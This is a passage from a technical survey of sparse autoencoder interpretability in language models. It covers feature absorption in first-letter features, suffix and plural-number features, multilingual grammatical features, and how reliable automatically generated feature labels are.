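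The same can happen with inflected forms. A layer 3 feature in Gemma 2 2B promotes "have", "has" and "had", and has an input score of 0.91. Steering with it produced "I believe the answer been found so far". "Been", which was further down the list of promoted words, often follows "have" but is not a form of it.

These results somewhat support the endings label for feature 2220. The feature is at layer 9, in the first quarter of Gemma 2 9B, where promoted tokens usually resemble the tokens on which a feature fires. "Ry", "ety" and "tory" are therefore more likely to reflect what activates the feature than what it predicts. Feature 10574 is at layer 21 of 26, where output features are more common, although Arad and colleagues did not test transcoders. Feature 368 is near the middle of its model, where promoted tokens are hardest to interpret.

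The input score would fail for feature 44151. The token "ly" has the lowest promoted score of all, so it cannot be among the top 20. The input score would therefore be zero even if the feature fired only on "ly".

### Reading the encoder as well

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read the weights of both the encoder and the decoder without running any text through the model. With e for a feature's row of the encoder and d for its direction in the decoder, the two lists are

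input scores = W_E e

output scores = W_U norm(d)

W_E contains the input vector of every token, W_U is the model's output matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output. Tokens with high input scores should help activate the feature, and the feature promotes tokens with high output scores. For feature 2220, the tokens with the highest input scores might be endings, words for emotions or neither.

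Liu and Deng counted the features with a recognisable list by checking whether the top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and whether the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. They called a feature "semantic" if it met all three thresholds, each set at the median of one reference layer. Using the output list, an average of 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met all three, most of them in early and late layers. These percentages depend on the thresholds, so they do not measure how many features have a meaning.

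The two lists gave different results in Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate input and output matrices. With the output list, almost no features passed in the first layers, but over half did in the last. With the input list, the pass rate was very high at first and negligible after the first third of the model. A label based only on promoted tokens would therefore miss most features in early layers that recognise a particular token. In Gemma 2, which uses one matrix for both input and output, the two lists gave similar results.

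Liu and Deng also tested whether the output lists predicted real effects. They removed 100 semantic features per layer from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each with another feature that fired at the same position. The semantic feature changed the score of its top token more in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 logits, depending on the layer, versus 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

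The word "semantic" is misleading for suffixes because tokens can pass the test by being spelled alike. One feature that passed promotes "ex", "EX", "exh", "EXC" and "eks", which share letters rather than a meaning. Feature 10574, with "ess", "ESS" and "esses", might well pass too. The GPT-2 list of "redients", "tons" and "lass" would probably fail, although those tokens are clearly connected as continuations of "ing".

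Some features mainly affect attention, the process by which the model moves information between tokens. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should influence attention in the next layer. Removing these features changed attention more than removing comparison features did in at least 88% of pairs. A feature for "-ing" could have this role if it helped the model attend from later tokens to the verb, and neither its top-activating examples nor its promoted tokens would show this.

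## The first-letter test and the gaps it found

The labels for feature 2220 are hard to check partly because there is no agreed list of words for "experiential states". Even to check a label like "progressive verbs", someone has to decide whether "building" is a verb in each sentence. Spelling is much easier to check, because the token " short" starts with S in every context and a simple program can find the first letter of every token in a model's vocabulary. So researchers can list all the tokens on which a "starts with S" feature should fire, including those that never appear among its top examples.

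In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues used such a list to test the Gemma Scope autoencoders. They found features that seem to detect a first letter but do not activate on some words that start with it.

### The spelling task

Each prompt gives Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, such as "tartan" with "T" and "mirth" with "M", followed by another word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model has to give. Each test word is a single token of English letters, with or without a leading space. The model is good at naming the first letter of both short and long tokens, but it gets worse at spelling whole tokens as they get longer.

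To check whether the activations contain the letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe for each letter on the activation vectors x at the test words. The probe is a logistic regression, which computes

P(letter) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

The researchers fit the direction w and the threshold b on 80% of the tokens and tested them on the other 20%. For each letter, they chose the feature whose encoder direction was most similar to w. One feature, or at most a couple, clearly stood out. Choosing the feature that best predicted the letter on its own gave nearly identical results.

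They then scored each chosen feature as a detector of its letter. The feature's precision is the share of its firings that are on tokens that start with its letter, and its recall is the share of tokens starting with that letter on which it fires. These two measures are swapped when scoring a label, so a word the feature misses lowers the feature's recall but the label's precision, while F1 is the same either way.

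### Results across Gemma Scope

Chanin and colleagues tested autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on all layers of Gemma 2 2B, and none matched the probe. The probe has an advantage because it is trained on the correct letters, but its success still shows that a single direction can detect the first letter in the activations.

The kind of error depended on L0, the average number of features active per token. At low L0, the features had high precision and low recall, so they rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many tokens that began with the right one. At high L0, the pattern reversed. Average F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 also varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

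To find out whether the model uses a feature to name the letter, the researchers set the feature to zero and measured the change in

m = logit of the correct letter − average logit of the other 25 letters

They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in, so that a poor copy of the activations would not affect the answer.

They also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the feature for the true letter and setting the feature for another letter to its usual strength. With the best autoencoders for layers 7 to 9, this shifted the prediction substantially towards the new letter on average, but the prediction changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Gaps in the features could explain some of these failures, because switching off a feature that is already inactive has no effect.

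### How "short" lost its S

Feature 6510 belongs to a layer 3 autoencoder with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59. It detects tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on " short", although the probe classifies that token correctly. Feature 1085 fires on " short" instead, and on variants such as "SHORT". Its top examples suggest that it is an ordinary token feature for one word.

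However, the direction of feature 1085 is slightly aligned with the probe's direction. Their cosine similarity is 0.12, about a fifth of the similarity between feature 6510 and the probe, but feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly. It therefore adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 would have.

Ablating feature 1085 on " short" lowered m by more than 6, while ablating any other feature had an effect well below 0.5. The feature might have been helping the model in some way other than through its spelling component, so Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 and repeated the ablation. It no longer had a significant effect. For this token, the model's ability to identify the first letter depends on the feature for "short".

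### Splitting and absorption

The same autoencoders also show feature splitting. In one for layer 0, the letter L has two features. Feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and feature 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, Chanin and colleagues trained probes on the best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted any rise in F1 above 0.03 as a split. For L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01.

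Splitting is not necessarily a problem for labels, since both L features can be labelled accurately and together they cover the letter. But the labels need to mention tokens. "Words that start with l" would be wrong for feature 7112, because one of its top examples is the token "la" inside the South Slavic word "naplaćuje".

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire where a narrower feature has taken over its role. Feature 6510, the general "starts with S" feature, did not fire on the token "short" because the "short" feature had absorbed the "starts with S" direction. The gap looks arbitrary, since "short" is as good an example as any other word starting with S.

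To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues first find all the split features for a letter. They then collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of those features are silent. A token counts as absorbed if one other feature has an ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than the next and a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025. The rate is

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens the probe correctly assigns to the letter

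Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 tokens starting with S, the main features don't fire on 200 of them, and 50 of those 200 meet the conditions for absorption. The absorption rate is then 5%. The measure leaves out tokens where several features share the absorbing role or where the main feature still fires weakly, so it probably underestimates absorption.

The researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including ones they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those with a lower L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the measure works only up to layer 17. After that, attention has already moved the information about the letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so ablating a feature at the test word has little effect.

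### Why the sparsity penalty favours gaps

Two nested properties are enough to show the cause. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for everything else about the word "short". Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. Other words with S produce the vector s, and "short" produces s + t. An autoencoder with two features, A and B, can rebuild these vectors perfectly in two ways:

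| Solution | Direction of A | Direction of B | Other words with S | "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | s | t | A = 1 | A = 1, B = 1 | 2λ |
| Full absorption | s | s + t | A = 1 | B = 1 | λ |

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so only the penalty differs, and it is lower with absorption. The encoder can keep A inactive on "short" by measuring s − t, which is 1 for the other words and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short".

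Chanin and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases from none to full. They also trained an autoencoder on simulated data in which the general property occurred 25% of the time and the narrow one 5%, always together with the general one. The average total activation is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. The autoencoder learned the absorbed solution. When the properties occurred independently, it recovered each one separately.

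In the table, B's direction is longer than 1, which some training methods do not allow. Under those methods, B would have to fire at √2 (about 1.41), which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption. TopK autoencoders have no penalty, but absorption frees one of their limited number of active features for something else. A simulated version of TopK also learned the absorbed solution.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general property varied in the simulation, the general feature sometimes fired at 0.22 alongside the narrow one, instead of at 1. In another simulation, where the narrow property occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 when both were present.

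### Labels that fit every example

The label "starts with S" can fit every top-activating example of feature 6510 and still be wrong about " short", because all the examples come from places where the feature fires. Sampling from the whole activation range would not reveal the gap either. A detection test would reveal it only if one of the negative snippets contained " short".

The label "short" for feature 1085 is also incomplete, because it describes the tokens on which the feature fires but not the feature's role in spelling. A researcher who used labels to trace how the model names first letters would probably include feature 6510 and overlook feature 1085. Chanin and colleagues warn that such a trace may need many more features than expected, since each absorbed word adds its own feature.

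An accurate label for feature 6510 would have to list its exceptions. A researcher can find exceptions to a spelling label by running the feature on the whole vocabulary, but most other labels have no complete list of correct answers to check against.

### From first letters to suffixes

A token's last letters are as fixed as its first. " going" always ends in "ing", so a token feature for " going" is nested inside a word-ending feature for "-ing", just as "short" is nested inside "starts with S". Autoencoders have many features for single common words, so the conditions for absorption seem to be present.

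Grammatical features fit this pattern less closely. The token " building" can be a noun, so a feature for it is not strictly nested inside one for progressive verbs. Any absorption should then be weaker, as in the simulation where the narrow property sometimes occurred without the broad one. One of the study's authors expected absorption for parts of speech, such as a "noun" feature that fails to fire on "dogs" and "cats" because narrower features fire instead, but said that confirming this would need an experiment. No test for word endings seems to have been published either.

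Absorption also makes results from the word list proposed for GPT-2 feature 18298 harder to interpret. If the feature doesn't fire on " going", it could be a token feature for "ing", as the test was meant to show, or a word-ending feature that misses " going" because another feature has absorbed it. The feature's low density doesn't rule out the second explanation, because absorption of the most common "-ing" words would lower the density.

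A direct test could follow the first-letter study:

1. Collect the tokens in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary that end in "ing", including " king" and " thing", and a similar number that do not, with similar lengths and frequencies.
2. Give the model examples such as "walked" with "ed" and "softly" with "ly", then ask for the ending of each test word. If the model cannot do this, the ablations in step 5 will not be informative.
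3. Train a probe for "ends in -ing" on 80% of the tokens, choose the most similar feature and check whether it has split, for instance into "ing" and "ING".
4. Among the remaining tokens, find those that the probe classifies correctly but on which the chosen features are silent.
5. On these missed tokens, ablate the other active features one at a time and record the change in the score of "ing". If one has a large effect, remove the probe's direction from it and repeat the ablation.

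The results could distinguish several kinds of feature:

| Response to tokens ending in "ing" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fires on nearly all, including " king" | Word-ending feature with little absorption |
| Fires on most, but narrower features take over on some words | Word-ending feature with absorption |
| Fires on " going" and similar verbs, but not on " king" or " thing" | Feature for the suffix or for a verb form |
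| Fires only on the separate token "ing" | Token feature, or a word-ending feature that has lost almost every whole word |

Rare whole-word tokens would help with the last row, since they are the least likely to have their own features. If the feature doesn't activate on those either, it is probably a token feature.

Testing for progressive verbs would require a second probe, trained on sentences rather than single words. Only the preceding words distinguish the verb in "She is building" from the noun in "They sold the building", so a probe could learn to detect "is" instead of the verb form. To check for this, the test sentences should use different contexts from the training sentences, such as "They kept building".

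### Attempts to reduce absorption

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made the first-letter task part of a standard set of tests for autoencoders. Their version replaces ablation with a calculation that works at every layer, and it includes partial absorption and cases where several features share the role. For each token that the probe classifies correctly, it measures how much of the probe's direction comes from the main features (M) and how much from other features (A). If the main features supply less than the full amount in the model's activation, the token's score is

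absorption score = A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is 0. For example, if the main features contribute 0.2 and the others 0.6, the score is 0.75. An autoencoder's result is the average score over all these tokens.

This version doesn't show whether the model uses the absorbing features. Its published settings have no minimum similarity, so any active feature that points even slightly in the probe's direction adds to A, and some of the score may come from incidental overlap. The score is not comparable with the earlier absorption rate.

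Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types and mainly compared those for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. As the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, absorption became worse for every type, though only slightly for the Matryoshka autoencoder. Automatic label scores generally improved over the same range. A larger autoencoder can therefore have better-scoring labels even though its general features have more gaps.

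Bart Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka autoencoder to learn general and specific features together. It arranges the features in nested groups, and the smallest group has to reconstruct the activations on its own. Suppose that "starts with S" is in the smallest group and "short" is only in a larger one. On "short", the smallest group's squared error is 1 if the general feature fires and 2 if it does not, so absorption increases that group's error. Absorption would not be penalized in this way if both features were in the smallest group.

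Matryoshka autoencoders had the least absorption in the benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs beat the others by 30% to 40% on the measures with the clearest differences, which include absorption. But Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK ones at the usual L0. Google DeepMind has since used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, its autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models.

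*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the nesting into the autoencoder more directly. A feature can have a parent, and it fires only when its parent does. If "starts with S" is the parent of "short", it must fire whenever "short" does, although it could still fire very weakly. But each feature has only one parent, which could be a problem for words. " going" both starts with G and ends in "-ing", and making its feature a child of one of these features would not stop it from absorbing the other.

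Two features can fire together without being parent and child. Cao and colleagues found a feature for time words, such as "today" and "morning", that fired weakly whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. They therefore use a loss, like the Matryoshka autoencoder's, that encourages the parent's direction to contribute to what the child represents.

On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 features, the tree autoencoders had about as little absorption as Matryoshka ones and less than TopK, and they reconstructed the activations better than both. Their main drawback is that many of their features are dead, meaning they almost never fire, because a child feature gets little training when its parent is inactive. In the same comparison, an autoencoder based on matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but more absorption than TopK, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee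 that general features are complete.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace single directions with groups of directions. They argue that some properties need more than one dimension. For example, the names of the months form a ring in the activations of Mistral-7B. Two features are enough for a two-dimensional property if they can fire together, but if only one can fire at a time, the number of features needed grows at least in proportion to the accuracy required.

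Dalili and Mahdavi's autoencoder limits the number of active groups but lets the directions within an active group combine freely. In Mistral-7B, its two main groups for months account for 67% of the activity on month names among the groups selected for responding to them. In an ordinary autoencoder, the 12 main features account for 28% of the activity among the selected features. Dalili and Mahdavi report less absorption than in ordinary autoencoders on both GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but reconstruction was less accurate in GPT-2 comparisons with matched budgets.

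## Plural endings, plural meaning and other languages

A token's first letter never changes, so the first-letter test could compare a feature with a fixed list. Grammatical number is harder to test because most English plurals end in "s", so a feature for the plural and a feature for a final "s" would fire on nearly the same nouns.

A few words can distinguish features for plural endings from features for plural meaning. "Men" is plural but doesn't end in "s", "bus" ends in "s" but is singular, and "deer" can be either, depending on the context. Verbs help too, since the "-s" in "she goes" marks the singular. The table shows how each kind of feature should respond to the last word.

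| Text | Word-ending feature for "-s" | Plural feature that depends on the token alone | Plural feature that uses context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| The men | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| The bus | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| She goes | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| One deer | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Two deer | Silent | Silent | Fires |

### Finding features for number

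Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced how Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model, matches English verbs to their subjects. They trained separate autoencoders on the model's input vectors, on what each layer's attention and neurons add to the activation vector, and on the output matrix. They then repeated the analysis of input-vector features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

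Their prompts came in pairs that differed only in the number of one noun:

- In "The man in the park", the verb has to agree with a noun before a short phrase.
- In "The man that the dog sees", it has to agree with a noun before a relative clause.
- In "The man that the dog", it has to agree with the nearer noun, "dog".

A fourth set had longer relative clauses. To find candidate features, Solinsky and Pakhomov compared each feature's activations on the two versions of the prompts, using a measure called Cliff's delta:

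δ = P(plural value > singular value) − P(plural value < singular value)

They kept features with a δ above 0.7 or below −0.7. If there are no ties, a δ of 0.7 means that a random plural value is higher than a random singular value 85% of the time.

A feature can pass this test without affecting the verb, so they also measured the model's preference for singular verbs. For each of 367 verbs, they took

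ln [P(singular form) / P(plural form)]

and combined the results into one score, B, which gives more weight to likely verbs. They used many verbs because a single pair would be misleading. For example, a feature that promotes the progressive, as in "is going", could also change the scores of "is" and "are".

All of these verb forms are single tokens, such as " go" and " goes", so the model makes a verb singular by choosing a different token, not by adding "s".

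The last step was an intervention. Solinsky and Pakhomov set a feature on the noun to the value it has in the paired prompt and calculated B again. When they lowered a plural feature on a plural noun, the strength of the effect was

strength = (B after the change − B plural) / (B singular − B plural)

A strength of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the verb preference matches the singular prompt's. Suppose B is 2 for "The dog in the park" and −2 for "The dogs in the park". If lowering a feature on "dogs" raises B from −2 to 1, the strength is 3/4. The same calculation in the other direction gives the strength of adding the feature to "dog".

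### From plural noun to plural verb

Pythia processes the plural in three stages, which Solinsky and Pakhomov call "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" and "generate a plural verb". The matrix subject is the subject of the main clause. In "The dogs that the woman sees", it is "dogs", so the next verb should be "are".

The first stage depends only on the token itself, because the first block of neurons receives nothing from the other tokens. Feature 134 of this block fires on " dogs". When Solinsky and Pakhomov activated it on a singular noun, as in "The man in the park", the model predicted plural verbs over singular ones. Features 47 and 829 of the same block had the same effect.

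Attention then carries the subject's grammatical number to later tokens by two routes. The direct route goes from the subject to the last token, where feature 966 of the final attention layer fires. Lowering feature 134 on the subject removed 75% of the difference in feature 966 between plural and singular prompts. A single attention head accounted for 56% of this connection.

The other route passes through the token right after the subject, here "that". Two features compete there, one associated with plural subjects and one with singular subjects. The singular feature inhibits feature 429 of a later attention layer. A plural subject suppresses the singular feature, so feature 429 can fire.

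Feature 429 then fires on every token of the relative clause, and it is the closest match to "plural matrix subject". The active tokens "that", "the" and "woman" share neither an ending nor a grammatical number, so an explainer would have to use the plural noun before them to label the feature correctly.

At the last token, two features of the output matrix affect the choice of verb. Feature 2871 promotes "are", "have" and "do", and feature 3016 promotes "is", "has" and "says". Both are output features, like the Gemma features that help predict an ending. In every set of prompts, a plural subject influenced the verb mainly by suppressing the singular feature. The plural feature also promotes French "sont" and Portuguese "são" ("they are") and Italian "hanno" ("they have"), so its tokens share a grammatical form rather than a spelling.

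The second route can also cause errors. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular to agree with "minister", but feature 429 is active because of "lawyers". Removing the feature from the last token made singular verbs more likely. That the feature responds to "lawyers" even here supports the label "plural matrix subject".

Solinsky and Pakhomov could not find features that explain how attention locates the subject. They trained autoencoders on the vectors that determine which tokens attend to which, then removed features one at a time from one important attention head. Removing a feature cut the connection between subject and verb by more than half in about 11.0% of cases, but removing a random direction did so in 11.6%.

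### "Men", "deer" and surnames in "-s"

In Pythia's input vectors, the tokens that most strongly activate feature 108 include "men", "women", "children" and "people", along with regular plurals such as "farmers" and "companies". A feature for the ending "-s" would miss the first four, so feature 108 doesn't follow spelling alone. The label "plural nouns" would be too broad, though, because nearly all of the top tokens refer to people or organisations.

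The evidence for feature 1173 is less clear. Its top tokens are mostly objects, such as "balloons", "lamps" and "batteries". Every token on the published list ends in "s", so the label "words ending in -s" fits the list as well as "plural nouns". The feature's effect on verbs favours the grammatical label, since a model that treated every final "s" as plural would make verb agreement mistakes after "bus". Measuring the feature on " bus" would be a more direct test.

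Feature 365 responds to plurals connected with art, religion and communication, such as "songs" and "churches". Its list also contains "Davies" and "Richards", surnames that end in "s" but are normally singular, and "Music", which is not plural and does not end in "s". All three features affect agreement, but only the list for feature 108 clearly includes irregular plurals.

Apparently no one has run a test of this kind on "deer", which Solinsky and Pakhomov mention only as a noun whose number the model would have to mark in another way. The token " deer" has the same input vector in the singular and the plural, so any feature that depends only on that vector, including feature 134, has the same value for both.

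Their method could still handle this case. "One deer" and "two deer" differ only in the word before the noun, so any feature with different values on " deer" must be using the context, not the spelling. If changing that feature also changed the verb, that would be strong evidence that the feature is grammatical.

### Removing and adding the plural

The table shows how strongly the main plural feature in each model's input vectors affected the verb. The first number in each cell is the effect of removing the feature from a plural noun, and the second is the effect of adding it to a singular noun.

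| Model and feature | "The man in the park" | "The man that the dog sees" | "The man that the dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 97 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 533 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 440 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

A single feature had a large effect in all three models. In Gemma, removing feature 533 from the nearer noun had a strength of 1.10, so the model preferred singular verbs slightly more than it did after a real singular noun. Adding a feature in Pythia or Gemma had a much smaller effect. With the invented scores of 2 and −2, a strength of 0.26 would lower B from 2 to only 0.96, and the model would still prefer singular verbs.

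Solinsky and Pakhomov found eight relevant features in Pythia's input vectors, three in Gemma's and four in Llama's, although the autoencoders for the larger models had more features in total. They take this as a sign that their method could work on even larger models. However, they traced the full path from noun to verb only in Pythia, so the results for Gemma and Llama do not show whether those models have counterparts of features 429 and 966.

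### Is the singular unmarked?

Linguists call a contrast privative if one side has a mark and the other lacks it. The spelling of regular English nouns is privative, since "dogs" adds an ending to "dog". In a binary system, the singular and the plural would each have their own mark. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that all three models mainly use a privative system, with the plural marked and the singular as the default.

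Their main evidence is that nearly all the noun features they found are high for plurals and low for singulars. In Pythia, singular noun features appeared only with the longest prompts. They found just one singular noun feature in the input vectors of the two larger models, and it was in Llama. The model's preference for singular verbs is also evidence, because a plural noun has to suppress that preference.

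They also cite the difference between removing and adding a feature, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If a single mark made a noun plural, adding it to "dog" should work about as well as removing it from "dogs". The Pythia result looks more like what would happen if a plural needed several features at once. Removing any one of them would weaken the plural, but adding one to a singular noun would not be enough to make it plural.

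The strengths for Pythia fit this explanation. With the relative-clause prompts, the removal strengths of the eight features add up to 3.6, where 1 is the whole difference between plural and singular. The strengths for adding them add up to only 0.79. Llama is closer to a system with one mark, because adding its main feature usually works better than removing it. Gemma is harder to explain, because it has one dominant feature but still responds more to removal.

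The autoencoder itself could explain the shortage of singular features. Suppose that the model marks both numbers, so that a singular noun has the vector n + s and a plural noun has n + p. An autoencoder can reconstruct both vectors perfectly in several ways:

| Directions learned | Active features, singular | Active features, plural | Average if 30% of nouns are plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| n, s and p | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
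| n + s and p − s | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| n + p and s − p | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |

The second solution uses the fewest active features as long as singular nouns are more common than plural ones. It has a plural feature but no separate singular one, although the model in this example marks both. The lack of singular features is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't mark the singular.

A test without an autoencoder could avoid this problem. Researchers could take the average difference between plural and singular noun vectors and measure where words without grammatical number, such as prepositions, lie along that direction. These words should be close to the singular nouns if the system is privative, and between the singular and plural nouns if it is binary.

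Solinsky and Pakhomov also point to studies in which people process plurals as the marked form. They suggest that the asymmetry comes from the language that people and models learn from, but they do not claim that people and models process that language the same way.

### Labels that are right about firing and wrong about role

Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia has more features that mark plural nouns than features that affect the verb. A label such as "plural nouns" can therefore describe exactly when a feature fires but mislead readers about its effect. Researchers who used such labels to trace how the model predicts "is" or "are" would include features that don't affect the prediction. The experiments measured only verbs, so these features may still have other uses, such as helping to predict "they" or "these".

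The opposite mistake is to assume from an intervention that the model normally uses a feature for a task. The normal activations of feature 961, from a later block of neurons, follow the number of the nearer noun, and Pythia does not use the feature for agreement across a relative clause. But it strongly promoted plural verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov added it at the end of the relative-clause prompts. That result alone would suggest that the model uses it to make the verb agree with the main subject.

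They therefore checked that a feature has clearly different values in singular and plural prompts before the intervention. This check would rule out feature 961 as the explanation for long-distance agreement, and measuring the effect on the verb would rule out the plural noun features that don't affect it.

Faster methods can miss important features. Solinsky and Pakhomov first searched with gradients, which estimate the effect of a very small change. For the prompts with a nearer noun, this search found only feature 134, although full-sized changes to features 47 and 829 also had strong effects. The gradient search also missed features in Gemma and Llama, so Solinsky and Pakhomov tested all 16,384 and 32,768 features of the input vectors individually.

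### Features shared across languages

A single feature could also respond to the same grammatical property in several languages that spell it differently. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in Llama 3 8B, trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages.

They used sentences in those 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection with grammatical annotations for each word. For each language and property, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a probe on the sum of a sentence's activation vectors at the middle layer. They then estimated which autoencoder features most affected each probe and kept the top 32.

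For some properties, the overlap between languages reached 50%, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number in any of the sets. For two languages, that would be about 21 shared features out of 32 each. Feature 22860 was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that inflect for it.

Shared spelling would not easily explain that feature, since languages such as French and Hebrew have different alphabets. The overlap for number is less conclusive on its own, because English, French and Spanish all write many plurals with a final "s". An overlap between English and Turkish, whose plural ending is "-lar" or "-ler", would be better evidence.

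Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features and tested the probes again. They called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. In Llama 3, removing all the multilingual features lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of them lowered it to 64%, so a small number of widely shared features accounted for most of the effect. However, they ranked the features partly by the strength of their effect, so that quarter also included many of the most influential ones.

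Some of the shared features respond to more than one grammatical property. The feature sets for different grammatical values overlapped by 13.9% on average, but masculine and singular shared 40.6% of their features. This makes sense because a word such as French "il" ("he") is both. The label "singular" could therefore be accurate but incomplete for a feature that also responds to masculine forms.

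These probes show whether a sentence contains a property, but not which word expresses it or whether the model uses the information. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore tried to change translations between English, French, German and Turkish. They chose one feature by hand for each property and set it to a multiple of its highest normal activation while Llama 3 translated. They then ran the translation through the unmodified model and used the probes to check whether the number, gender or tense had changed.

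Changing a single feature often changed the intended grammatical property, for instance by replacing a masculine pronoun with a feminine one, but for some properties it often failed. The other grammatical properties rarely changed. This is good evidence that some of the features affect grammar across languages, since the probes took the finished text as input and could not detect the altered feature directly.

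The method needed adjustment for each property and language, and some translations became incoherent. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the translation. As in Pythia, a feature can carry grammatical information without much affecting the output.

### Russian features labelled as word endings

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for features specific to a single language in Llama 3.2 1B, using text in 15 languages. To count as specific to Russian, a feature had to fire on more than 10% of the Russian tokens and in at least 98% of the Russian examples. It also had to fire less than half as often in every other language. They found 540 language-specific features among about two million, including 26 for Russian.

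GPT-4.1 labelled each feature from 40 top-activating examples. Andrylie and colleagues summarise the Russian labels in layers 7 to 12 as describing stems, suffixes, case, tense and aspect. But the tokens they list for some Russian features include " Александ", which is the start of the name "Alexander" rather than an ending.

The list comes from one German sentence about the chess player Olga Girja, which also gives her name in Russian. The researchers were examining why a classifier based on these features had mistaken the sentence for Russian. The Russian form of her name is the only Russian text in it, so a feature for Russian suffixes or any other part of Russian words could fire only on that name or on the German text. The list therefore shows how the features responded to an unusual sentence, not which examples led to their labels.

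Two features in this sentence need different explanations. Feature 56594 in layer 10 fires on the name in both alphabets, including " Alexand" and "row". Andrylie and colleagues describe it as a named-entity feature and an exception to the pattern of Russian labels, so it doesn't conflict with a label about endings.

Feature 121507 in layer 6 fires on " Александ" and on "га", the end of "Ольга" ("Olga"). The label "word endings" would be wrong for the first token, but a broader one such as "pieces of Russian words" would fit both. The summary for the early layers also covers more than endings, since it mentions morphemes and prefixes. This example alone does not show that the feature's label is wrong.

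The tokeniser makes such labels harder to judge. It splits the patronymic "Александровна" into "Александ", "ров" and "на", while a linguist would divide it into the name "Александр" and the suffix "-овна". Neither token boundary falls between the name and the suffix, but the tokens still look like a stem and two suffixes, so an explainer could easily mislabel a feature for common Russian tokens as one for morphology.

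Andrylie and colleagues scored the labels with detection and fuzzing, using 50 examples that activated each feature and 50 that did not. Across all languages, median accuracy was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Precision averaged 0.85 and recall 0.64. They attribute the lower recall to labelling from top examples.

These scores are weak evidence of whether a Russian feature responds to endings, because the negative examples were easy to rule out. Each Russian feature fires in at least 98% of the Russian examples, so most of the negative examples must be in other languages, and even the label "Russian text" might score well in the detection test.

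A feature's top examples can also leave out the language that researchers selected it for. Feature 97688 in layer 10 met the criteria for Turkish and fires much more often in Turkish, but it fires more strongly on verb endings in Romance languages. A label based on its top examples would describe those endings.

The interventions tested which language the model writes in, not its grammar. Amplifying the Russian features could make the model switch to Russian mid-text. Weakly suppressing them raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by about 5% for Russian, 7% for Bulgarian and 5% for Korean, so the effect at this setting was not specific to Russian. Andrylie and colleagues changed all of a language's features together, so the results do not show what any single feature does.

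Russian words could help show whether a feature responds to an ending or to its grammatical meaning. "Книга" ("book") is singular and ends in "-а", but so does the plural "окна" in "эти окна" ("these windows"). After "много" ("many"), "book" takes the plural form "книг", which has no ending. A word-ending feature for "-а" should respond to "книга" and "окна", a plural feature to "окна" and "книг", and a feature for Russian text to all three. If a feature followed the plural pattern and removing it from "эти окна" made a singular verb more likely, both its activations and its effect would support the plural label.

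## Suffix-like features in networks with random weights

A label can describe a feature accurately even if the language model never learned the pattern. Researchers can test this by labelling features from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. If those features also get suffix labels with high scores, a high score is not evidence that training produced the feature.

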